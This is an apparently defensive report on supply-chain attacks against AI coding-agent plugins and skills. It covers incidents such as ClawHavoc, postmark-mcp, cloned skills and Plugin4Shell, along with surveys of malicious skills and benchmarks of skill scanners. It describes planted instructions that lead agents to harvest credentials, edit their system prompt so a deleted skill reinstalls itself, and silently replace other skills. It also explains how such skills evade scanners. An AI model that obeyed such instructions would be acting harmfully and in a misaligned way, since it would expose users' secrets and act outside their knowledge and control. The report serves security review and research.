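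### Guidance for maintainers and reviewers

Red Hat's August 2026 guide starts with the repository from which users install plugins. Its main aim is to stop an attacker with one stolen account from sending malicious code to every user.

| Red Hat's recommendation | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second person reviews every change, and maintainers can't bypass this | Text and code | A change that looks routine |
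| Named owners approve changes to release and automation files | Identity and code | An owner whose account an attacker controls |
| Automated checks look for leaked secrets and unsafe commands | Code | Harmful instructions in ordinary English |
| Tests enforce the plugin's promises, such as making no network calls | Behavior | Situations that the tests don't create |
| A document lists what the plugin reads and sends | Reach, as the maintainer declares it | Access that the maintainer forgot or left out |

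Of these, the tests that check a maintainer's promises are the most useful to an outside reviewer, who can run them instead of relying on the written promise alone. For example, a maintainer who claims that a plugin never uses the network can include a test that fails if it does.

Red Hat recommends that a person read every line of a skill as if it were program code. It lists four warning signs: access to files outside the task, ways to send data out, language that puts the skill's instructions ahead of the user's request, and passages that encourage the reader to skim. A legitimate skill may show most of these signs, so the reviewer has to judge whether the skill's purpose explains them. For example, a skill that checks a project's settings has no reason to read the user's cloud passwords, even if it includes a technical-sounding explanation for doing so.

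OpenAI and Anthropic both scan skills automatically, so Red Hat's claim that harmful instructions in skills have "no automated defense" is too strong, although the existence of these scans doesn't show how accurate they are.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, treats these problems as part of a wider supply chain problem. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025, includes a category for weaknesses in the third-party tools, prompts and other components that agents load. OWASP recommends pinning these components by content hash and preparing a way to disable a compromised one quickly. Being able to disable a component matters because pinning also preserves any flaw that the reviewer missed.

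Red Hat's guide also includes a five-minute check in which users look at whether other people review changes, whether releases have tags and whether there is a contact for reporting flaws. According to the guide, a determined attacker could create a repository that passes. The check can also be unfair to a careful person who maintains a small plugin alone and has nobody to review their changes. An organization that wants such a plugin can copy the approved version into its own marketplace and review each later change before employees receive it.

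## Incidents and disclosed flaws

A reviewer can miss a danger that was in the plugin from the start, the danger can arrive after the review, or the client can install something other than what the reviewer approved. The main cases below include all three. In some, attackers targeted real users, while in others, security researchers demonstrated an attack or found a flaw.

| Case | Kind | Component | When the danger arose | Question that could have exposed it |
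|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Attack | Skills | From the start | Who publishes the extra program the skill asks for? |
| Redirected dependencies | Demonstration | Skill | From the start | Where does the skill get the libraries it installs? |
| postmark-mcp | Attack | Local MCP server | Later, in an update | What changed since the reviewed version? |
| Cloned skills | Attack | Skills | Later, in an update | Does this skill come from the original publisher? |
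| Changed link | Demonstration | Skill and an outside web page | Later, outside the package | Who controls the pages that instruct the agent? |
| Plugin4Shell | Disclosed flaw | Client | In the client | Do the installed files match the approved commit? |

Case reports can't show how common such attacks are, because they leave out every attack that nobody noticed. Most of the companies that publish these reports also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to present a case as large and new. Their figures for the scale of an attack call for more caution than their descriptions of files that others can inspect.

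### Dangers present from the start

ClawHub supplies skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills then in the catalogue and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The largest group posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others as YouTube utilities or as ClawHub's own software under a misspelled name.

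A ClawHavoc skill's documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware. On Macs, it matched Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version recorded keystrokes. Because users started the program themselves, a sandbox around the agent would not have contained it. A reviewer could have caught this by looking up who published the program and asking why the skill needed it.

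The remaining six skills used other techniques. Two contained working search code with a hidden command that gave an attacker control of the machine during an ordinary search. A third, disguised as a weather tool, read the assistant's credentials file and sent the contents to an outside address. Reading only the documentation and installation steps would have revealed none of this. A reviewer who recorded what each program reads and contacts would have had good reason to question all three, since a weather tool, for example, has no use for the assistant's credentials.

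Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal. At the time, according to The Hacker News (2026), anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, then added a way for signed-in users to report a skill. By default, ClawHub hides a skill once it has more than three separate reports. Hiding a skill can shorten an attack, but only if users notice something is wrong, and by then the malware may already have run.

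Removing listings didn't end the campaign. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) reports that a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February, and that a Snyk engineer found a renamed version later that day. Trend Micro found malicious skills that overlapped heavily with Koi's list. ClawHub had taken them down, but they were still in its GitHub repository and on other skill sites. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that attackers had published skills with the ClawHavoc malware as late as May 2026.

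An organization that blocked the first skill by name would have missed the renamed one. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News found that the campaign's skills all used the same control server. Blocking that server's address would have worked against renamed copies too, at least until the attackers switched servers.

The figures also vary with the date of the count. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, while the share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. These totals, like the 1,184 in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, don't measure how many people ran the malware.

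Sometimes an agent finds a malicious listing itself while searching on a user's behalf. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, investigated about 800 fake skills and MCP servers that delivered data-stealing malware. In one test, Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude searched the web and found a legitimate repository and one linked to the malware campaign. Giving an agent the address of an approved source is safer than letting it search for one.

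Prompt Security, owned by the security company SentinelOne, demonstrated an attack that would be harder for a user to notice. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes the risk from marketplace skills that teach Claude Code to manage dependencies, the outside libraries a project uses. In the demonstration, a plugin redirected the installation of these libraries, so an ordinary request for one could bring in an attacker's version.

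This plugin's stated job was installing libraries, so the harmful action would look normal, unlike the unusual request made by a ClawHavoc skill. The reviewer has to check which source the skill uses for packages and, after a trial run, whether the project's lockfile still lists the expected source. Uninstalling the plugin would not remove a library it had already added, and anyone who later ran the project's software could be running that library too.

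### Dangers that arrived later

The MCP server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its early versions, which the developer published on npm, worked as described. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of every message to an address the developer controlled. The company that later reported ClawHavoc discovered the change, and Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

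The server had to handle the user's emails to send them, so its access barely changed when it became malicious. A reviewer who had recorded that access would have known that a bad update could expose every message. The reviewer could have found the copying only by comparing the new version with the old one, or by sending a test message and checking its recipients in Postmark's records. Restricting the server's network access to Postmark would not have helped, because the copies went out through Postmark too.

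At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team at the security company Zenity, reported an attack campaign that used copied skills. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers published copies of real skills under similar names on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry. The copies were harmless at first. After their install counts grew, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect credentials.

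Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the malware searched more than 100 file locations for SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, and tokens for package registries such as npm. It also collected details of the machine and the user's Git identity. A stolen registry token can be especially damaging because an attacker may be able to use it to publish new malware under the victim's name.

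The Next Web notes that the 1.7 million installs of one family of these skills represent downloads, not victims. People who installed a clean copy were at risk only if they later received the altered one. But a high install count could have persuaded others that a skill was safe. Zenity (2026) describes one malicious skill that passed 250,000 installs, reached the top 150 on a popular registry and went undetected for several months. Comparing the clones' publisher with the original skill's would have exposed them even while they were still harmless.

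Vercel and GitHub removed the skills that Zenity Labs had reported. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that users still have to delete installed copies themselves. They should also replace any credentials the agent could read. Deleting the skill may not be enough, because Zenity found one that told the agent to change its system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill after a deletion. Another uninstalled Claude's own skill for creating skills and took its place without telling the user. A cleanup therefore has to cover the agent's other skills and its standing instructions.

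In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. It built a skill for designing a web page with Google's Stitch tool. The skill sent the agent to a setup page on a site AIR controlled. The Hacker News reports that the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. After people had installed it, AIR changed the setup page. Agents that followed the new instructions ran a script that did nothing except send the user's email address to AIR.

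AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. How the skill spread is easier to check. The maintainers of a marketplace repository with around 36,000 GitHub stars accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the file still public in that repository on 23 September. The script did little, but it ran on the machines of people who apparently hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

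Pinning the version would not have helped, because the package stayed the same. The reviewer needed to list every outside page from which the skill took instructions and find out who owned it. The setup page was presented as being about a Google product, but Google didn't own the domain. Anthropic's directory rule against instructions that fetch further instructions would also have excluded the skill, if a reviewer or scanner had recognized what the link was for.

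A link can become dangerous even if the skill's author is honest. In September 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Manifold Security had found placeholder domains, which authors write into files as stand-ins for real addresses, redirecting some visitors to scams. The domains appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. A reviewer's list of outside addresses should therefore include those that look like examples. Authors can avoid the problem by using the domains that internet standards reserve for this purpose, which nobody can buy.

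### Plugin4Shell

AIR found Plugin4Shell in May 2026 and published it on 17 September. The flaw was in the clients, not in any plugin. *Plugin4Shell* lists four affected coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. When a marketplace had pinned a plugin to a commit, these clients requested that commit but did not check that they had installed it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make a client install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned.

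Even if the marketplace were honest and its reviewer careful, the user would still get code that nobody had reviewed. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything, which is true for clients that install plugin updates automatically. Users who update manually would presumably be exposed only when they next installed or updated the plugin.

An attacker first needs control of a repository behind an approved plugin. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), this could happen if the author turned malicious, someone stole a maintainer's account or the repository changed hands. AIR says its earlier research found that repository takeovers affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents. If these figures are roughly right, the need to control a repository offers little protection. They also make it hard to accept AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply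 chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line of code: after fetching the plugin, the client compares the commit it has with the pin and stops if they differ. The client has to make this check because it fetches the files. AIR explains that a marketplace could reduce the risk for some clients by restricting where developers host their plugins, but this would exclude hosts that the clients officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

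AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September 2026 and found the following:

| Client | Fixed version | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June. Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists the new check. AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
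| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users and confirmed on 4 August that it won't fix the flaw |

Users could easily have missed the fix in Claude Code. The release notes for version 2.1.179 mention connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading speed, but not the new check. As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. Tools that find outdated software by matching CVE numbers therefore could not have detected the flaw.

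According to GitHub's documentation, pinning a Copilot plugin protects it from certain later changes in its repository, but Plugin4Shell defeats this protection. In any client, a reviewer shouldn't assume that pinning worked and can check by comparing the installed files with the approved commit. This check is also useful after updating Claude Code or Codex, because the new version may check only later installations and leave an earlier wrong copy in place. Until GitHub fixes Copilot, an organization can also install approved plugins from its own copies, which prevents an outside maintainer from replacing the code.

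## Surveys of public marketplaces

Researchers have collected thousands of items from public catalogues and checked them all by the same method to estimate how common dangerous plugins are. Most of these surveys cover skills, so there is much less evidence about whole plugins.

Researchers also surveyed older kinds of extensions. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found weak vetting, arbitrary names and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also change the program behind an Alexa skill after approval, much as the operator of a remote MCP server can today. Iqbal's 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT plugins raised privacy and safety concerns, partly because third parties wrote the plugins and the model relied on descriptions in ordinary language. Li and colleagues point out that no ChatGPT plugin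 code ran on the user's machine. Today's agent skills can run code there, so the older studies probably understate the damage a bad extension can do.

### Risky patterns and confirmed malice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two catalogues, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in December 2025 for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. Their tool, SkillScan, used fixed rules and a set of language-model classifiers to pick out suspicious skills, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged. SkillScan flagged 26.1% of the skills for at least one of 14 patterns, which the researchers call vulnerabilities.

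They use that word for deliberate malice, for careless code and for patterns that are merely risky, because SkillScan can't reliably tell these apart. Each flagged skill counts once, at its highest severity:

| Severity | Example of a pattern | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Instructions hidden in a comment | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Medium | Sending data to a fixed outside address | 2,522 | 8.1% |
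| Low | A dependency without an exact version | 3,985 | 12.8% |

Almost half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but their own manual review doesn't support this. They found clear signs of malice in 23 of the 87 skills they considered most dangerous. A pattern alone is weak evidence of malice. For example, SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in a smaller sample, but about two-thirds of the 60 flagged skills that the researchers read behaved as a legitimate testing tool would.

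SkillScan flagged 40.6% of skills with bundled scripts and 24.2% of skills with only instructions. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.12 and describes this as scripts making a vulnerability 2.12 times as likely. That overstates the difference, because odds are the number of flagged skills divided by the number of unflagged ones, and the share of skills flagged is only about 1.7 times as high. Because only 11.5% of the skills had scripts, a reviewer who treated skills without scripts as safe would skip about four in five of the flagged ones.

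Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked only for deliberate malice. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two catalogues in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Fixed patterns and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these several times in an isolated container with fake keys, for up to 60 seconds. Of the 4,287, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
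3. Two researchers independently read the logs and code of the 762. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected.

The rates of 26.1% and 0.16% can both be correct because they measure different things. If `collect_changes.py`, the script in the release-notes plugin, installed a library without specifying its version, SkillScan could count the skill as vulnerable for that alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues would count it only if they saw it do something harmful and judged that its author intended the harm.

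The 0.16% figure could be too high or too low. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 157 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and upheld only 95 as malicious, which would lower the rate to about 0.10%. They classified 34 as harmless and the other 28 as either risky without bad intent or impossible to decide. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the catalogues removed all 157, but this is weak evidence that all were malicious, because a catalogue may remove anything that security researchers report.

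However, the 60-second runs missed some attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% contained attacks that became visible only over several sessions. If the sample was representative, this would add about 80 malicious skills and raise the rate to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the test. A dormant trigger isn't necessarily malicious, but if all the skills with dormant triggers were malicious, the rate would be about 4%.

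One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, using the same template to imitate a different brand in each. The survey's percentages for malicious skills therefore largely describe one campaign. For example, 84.2% of the dangerous passages were in `SKILL.md` and 8.5% in program files, but those proportions might have been reversed if a different attacker had published most of the skills.

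Of the 157 skills, 115 did something that their documentation did not mention, most often contacting an undisclosed address. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 skills that similarly combined a harmless stated purpose with a hidden payload. Of these, 34 were malicious installers, which run a harmful setup step with the user's permissions. A reviewer should therefore compare the documentation with what the skill does both during setup and during its normal task.

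### Leaked credentials

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, searched for skills that expose passwords, keys or tokens in ways their task doesn't require. They drew a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP in February 2026. They selected 3,156 that seemed to handle credentials unsafely and ran them in Claude Code with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. After manual review, they counted 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) that leaked credentials, and judged 437 of them careless and 83 malicious.

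The most common mistake, found in 352 of the careless skills, was printing a secret. Programmers often print values while testing and forget to remove the line. This may do little harm in an ordinary program, but an agent's model reads the script's output. If `collect_changes.py` printed its access token, the token would enter the model's context, and the model could repeat it in a chat message.

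A skill that prints a secret is less serious than one that steals it, because an attacker still has to get the printed secret out of the session. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 behaved normally on ordinary tasks and leaked only when the researchers had planted hostile text. These skills are still worth fixing, because removing one line can stop the leak and nobody can reliably keep hostile text away from an agent.

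Searching the code for secrets would miss many of these problems. In 397 of the 520 skills, the researchers had to read the instructions and the code together to see the leak. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function that sends it to an undisclosed address.

Another 107 skills had a credential written directly into their files. After the researchers reported the problem, many developers deleted the credentials, but they remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository. The owner of a leaked credential therefore has to cancel it, not just delete it from the original repository.

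### Hidden dependencies

A skill can also be dangerous because of something it depends on. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, downloaded 1,434,046 of the skills that SkillsMP listed on 6 June 2026. They built a tool that searches each skill's header, instructions and scripts for dependencies, then follows those to find further ones. On 500 hand-labeled skills, the tool found 98% of the direct dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct.

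Of all the skills, 36.6% depended directly on another skill, a software package or an outside service. Only 1.4% had a header field that could declare such dependencies, so a reviewer who checked only that field would miss almost all the dependencies.

Most skills have short dependency chains, but a few have very large ones. A skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but those skills brought in 1,754 packages. Among skills with any dependencies, 22.4% acquired packages only through other skills. A reviewer should install the skill in a test environment and list the packages that get installed, because the skill's own files may not mention them.

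Jia and colleagues also searched for security problems along these chains. They found 6,097 skills with a pattern for downloading and running remote code, either in the skill itself or in a dependency. In 64% of these cases, the pattern was only in a dependency. These matches are not confirmed flaws, so they have the same weakness as SkillScan's results. The cases the researchers checked individually are stronger evidence. They found copies of known malicious ClawHub skills in another repository, where other skills could still depend on them. One skill still referred to postmark-mcp, the email server that had secretly copied users' messages.

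Names are a poor way to identify a dependency. In this survey, 58.7% of skills shared a name with at least one other skill, and nearly all of these had different contents. A review record should therefore include the repository, path and exact commit. Otherwise, a colleague who installs "the approved skill" by name could get an unrelated one.

### What surveys show about whole plugins

*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines 8,351 Claude Code plugins from 1,926 GitHub repositories. Because it is about maintenance, it gives no rate of dangerous plugins, but its results show how much reviewing components individually can miss.

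The researchers found that 34.4% of the plugins combined at least two types of component. The true share may be higher, because they looked for components only in the standard locations and a Claude Code manifest can put them elsewhere. One plugin had six types, including 56 commands and 11 subagents. A reviewer who checked only the skills would miss part of the package in at least a third of these plugins. A combination isn't dangerous in itself, since a command and a subagent may both be plain instructions.

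Duplicate names were a problem here too, with 38.7% of plugin names appearing more than once. Most of the duplicates came from large marketplaces that list plugins from other sources. Since a marketplace entry can change which hooks a plugin runs, two listings that seem to be for the same plugin need separate checks.

The plugins also changed quickly. Between October 2025 and March 2026, monthly commits that changed plugin files rose from 2,923 to 25,618, and were still rising when the study ended. Some of this growth came from new repositories, but authors also kept changing existing plugins. Repositories had a median age of 80 days and a median of 13 such commits. A review of one version could therefore be out of date within weeks.

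Commit descriptions can mislead a reviewer deciding what to reread. Hereiz and colleagues examined 50 commits labeled as documentation and found that 37 changed instructions that the model reads at runtime. Reviewers of ordinary software can often skip documentation changes, but in a plugin these changes can affect what the agent does.

After an update, a reviewer should compare every file with the approved version, including hooks and settings, because reading only the changed instructions can miss a changed hook. In plugins with several types of component, more than half of the merged changes that touched a hook left the skills unchanged, although some of these plugins may have had no skills.

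Surveys of skills occasionally find attacks that use other components. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a package whose hooks watched every tool call and sent the results to an outside server. Another package included an `.mcp.json` file that connected the user's agent to the attacker's workspace. Their survey doesn't measure how common such attacks are, because it collected skills and excluded MCP servers as a category.

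Adding up the vulnerability rates for a plugin's parts does not give the rate for plugins. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study in which 7.2% of MCP servers had vulnerabilities, but a plugin's server and skills often have the same author, so their faults probably occur together. Adding the rates would also miss harm that arises only when parts are combined, as with the two ClawHub skills in the Outlook test.

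### Detector error, missing items and duplicates

A survey's result depends on how often its detector is wrong. To test SkillScan, Liu, Wang and colleagues labeled 200 skills by hand and found vulnerabilities in 63. SkillScan flagged 52 of the 63, a recall of 82.5%. It also flagged 8 of the 137 others, a false positive rate of 5.8%. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were really vulnerable, was therefore 52 out of 60, or 86.7%. These numbers allow a correction to the survey's main result:

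```
true share ≈ (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)
           ≈ (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058)
           ≈ 0.265
```

The corrected share is almost the same as the original 26.1% because the missed skills and false alarms nearly cancel out. After also allowing for sampling error and changes in the language model's verdicts between runs, the researchers estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%.

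The errors would not cancel out for something as rare as deliberate malice. A detector with the same false positive rate would wrongly flag about 5,700 of the 98,380 skills in the later survey, in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious. Surveys of malicious skills therefore need someone to run the suspicious ones and read their code. Results also depend on the detector. Yang and colleagues found that one scanner reported serious problems in 50.4% of skills on ClawHub, and another in 28.0%.

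Missing skills could bias the results even if the detector were perfect. Liu, Wang and colleagues left out 7,353 skills because their repositories no longer existed. Developers delete repositories for many harmless reasons, but catalogues and hosts also remove malware. The missing skills outnumber the 1,619 with high-severity patterns by more than four to one, so the results would change considerably if even a modest share of them were malicious.

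Hereiz and colleagues kept only repositories with at least 10 GitHub stars, which excluded 81.7% of those they had found. This is reasonable for a study of maintenance, because many of the excluded repositories were experiments. A security survey would need to include them, because a newly published malicious plugin may have few stars. The researchers also excluded plugins stored outside the marketplace's own repository. These are among the plugins that most need a security review, because someone other than the marketplace's owner may control them.

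Duplicates make it unclear what a survey should count. Chen and colleagues found one malicious payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. A survey could count this as one attack or as hundreds. They found that 0.49% of their sample was malicious, about three times the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues had reported a month earlier. Copies may partly explain the difference, but the two teams also used different tests. The surveys are not fully independent checks on each other, because several researchers worked on both of them and on *Agent Skills in the Wild*.

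Removing exact copies from a survey still leaves many partial copies. Jia and colleagues found that just 0.52% of skills were identical to another, but Hereiz and colleagues cite a study of 20,000 skills in which 75% were at least partly copied from or into another skill. A survey shouldn't simply discard near-copies, because the small difference may be the attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a malicious skill that copied a legitimate presentation tool and added three lines telling the agent to run a script that secretly uploaded the user's files.

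The catalogues have also grown so fast that any percentage soon describes a small part of what is available. The numbers below come from the surveys' own counts of SkillsMP, which they obtained in different ways:

| Date | Skills on SkillsMP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15,082 | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 73,193 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| February 2026 | 170,226 | Chen and colleagues |
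| June 2026 | 1,640,440 | Jia and colleagues |
| Not given | More than 4 million skill files | Yang and colleagues |

These surveys weight every listing equally, regardless of how many people have installed it. The chance that a user's next skill will be malicious depends on which skills people install, so the 0.16% figure does not measure it. Attackers try to influence what people install by imitating known brands and raising their listings' install counts.

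## Tests of plugin and skill scanners

Scanning a plugin gives a reviewer a list of findings and often a verdict, such as "safe" or "do not install". The verdict's reliability depends on the scanner's recall (the share of malicious items it flags) and false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags). In 2026, several groups measured both by running scanners on skills already labeled malicious or harmless. They didn't test whole plugins, so their results provide little evidence of how well scanners work on hooks and MCP servers.

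### How scanners work

Most scanners combine some of four methods. The first, pattern rules, checks a file for known warning signs, such as a command that downloads and immediately runs a program. The second, code-flow analysis, follows data through a program. If `collect_changes.py` read an access token and later sent it to a web address, pattern rules might report two ordinary operations, but code-flow analysis could connect them.

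A reputation service checks whether anyone has already reported a file or web address as dangerous. The best known, VirusTotal, collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines. In model-based reading, a language model reads the instructions and scripts together and checks whether they fit the skill's stated purpose.

| Method | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Any readable file | They ignore the purpose of a command or phrase |
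| Code-flow analysis | Programs in the languages it supports | It can't interpret instructions in ordinary English |
| Reputation service | Program files and web addresses | New malware has no record yet |
| Model-based reading | Instructions and scripts | Its judgment can be wrong and can change between runs |

According to the documentation for Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, an open-source tool that offers all four methods, its code-flow analysis covers Python files and shell commands. A reviewer should therefore check which languages a plugin uses before relying on this method. The tool looks up program files on VirusTotal by hash and uploads unknown files only if the user opts in, which matters for a company's private plugins.

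A skill scanner may also cover only part of a plugin. In the release-notes plugin, `hooks.json` and `mcp.json` are outside the skill's folder, so a reviewer who scanned only that folder would miss both. Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* describes the company's separate scanner for MCP servers.

The rule that turns findings into a verdict matters too. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the documentation for another open-source scanner, gives each finding 50 points if it is critical, 25 if high, 10 if medium and 5 if low. If the skill has executable scripts, SkillSpector multiplies the total by 1.3. It advises against installing any skill that scores above 50. Suppose `collect_changes.py` starts Git as a separate program (high), the skill doesn't declare its permissions (medium), and one library has no fixed version (low):

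```
(25 + 10 + 5) × 1.3 = 52
```

SkillSpector would advise against installing this harmless skill, unless its optional language-model stage discarded one of the findings.

### What scanners catch and miss

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. They collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and took 27 from the scanners' own test suites. They also generated 3,214 with a language model, and kept only those that showed signs of the intended attack when an agent ran them. For harmless examples, they used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. These are seven of the results:

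| Configuration | Main method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco's scanner, with a model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco's scanner, without a model | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
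| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Reputation | 21.6% | 0.1% |

No configuration combined high recall with few false alarms. Guo and colleagues explain that harmful and legitimate skills often do the same things, such as installing a helper program or asking for an access token. The difference is usually that a malicious skill's task doesn't justify these actions, which a fixed rule can't check and a language model often gets wrong.

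Scanners caught attacks written entirely as instructions less often than attacks in code. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard flagged 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Cisco's scanner, run without a model, flagged 46.9% and 18.7%. A reviewer with little time should therefore read `SKILL.md` first and leave more of the code to the scanner.

The choice of malicious examples can reverse the ranking of scanners. On the 703 skills from public sources, VirusTotal had higher recall than AI-Infra-Guard (87.9% versus 74.0%). Most of these skills delivered conventional malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. It is therefore useful for detecting known malware but unreliable for most other dangers.

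Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built for other purposes, including detectors of malicious software packages and of prompt injection. Most either missed the majority of malicious skills or flagged almost all the harmless ones. One prompt injection detector flagged every skill in the test. Each kind of tool checks either a skill's code or its text, but not both, and combining their alerts mostly added false alarms.

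### Why scanners get it wrong

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets, then examined the errors by hand. The best detector overall was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more of the malicious skills, 94.6%, but flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones.

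The most common cause of false alarms was access to credentials or local settings, which accounted for 36% of the findings examined. For example, a scanner flagged a phone-calling skill because it sent its access key to the service that had issued the key, which is how signing in normally works. To judge such a finding, a reviewer needs to know where the credential goes and whether the task requires it.

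In the configurations with a language model, the scanner had detected the malicious content in 64% to 90% of the malicious skills it missed, but then rated it too low or dismissed it. A reviewer who reads only the verdict could therefore overlook a useful warning in the findings. The reviewer should also check whether the scanner skipped any files, because an incomplete scan can look like a clean one.

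A model-based scanner can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran each such scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On the 129 skills from the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues that they had classified as clearly malicious or harmless, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3%, SkillSpector on 57.4% and Cisco's scanner on 16.3%. The scanners' overall scores varied much less, so a benchmark can make a scanner look more consistent than it is on individual skills. Cisco's scanner can optionally repeat the model's analysis and keep only the findings that appear in most runs.

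### One scanner with very different results

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections into a set of 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 were malicious. It tested three scanners without a language model, using only the text of each `SKILL.md` rather than the whole package. Cisco's scanner caught 6.4% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector caught 3.3% and flagged 0.2%. SkillFortify caught 56.6% but flagged 45.1% of the harmless skills.

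These rates understate what the scanners can do with a complete skill, because none of them could find malicious code in a script they never received. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested Cisco's scanner on complete skills, 80 malicious and 60 harmless, and counted a single alert of any severity as a flag. Their results look as if they came from a different tool:

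| Study | Setup for Cisco's scanner | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | `SKILL.md` only, no model | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Complete skills, no model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Complete skills, no model | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Complete skills, no model, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | Complete skills, GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
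| Yang and colleagues | Complete skills, Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
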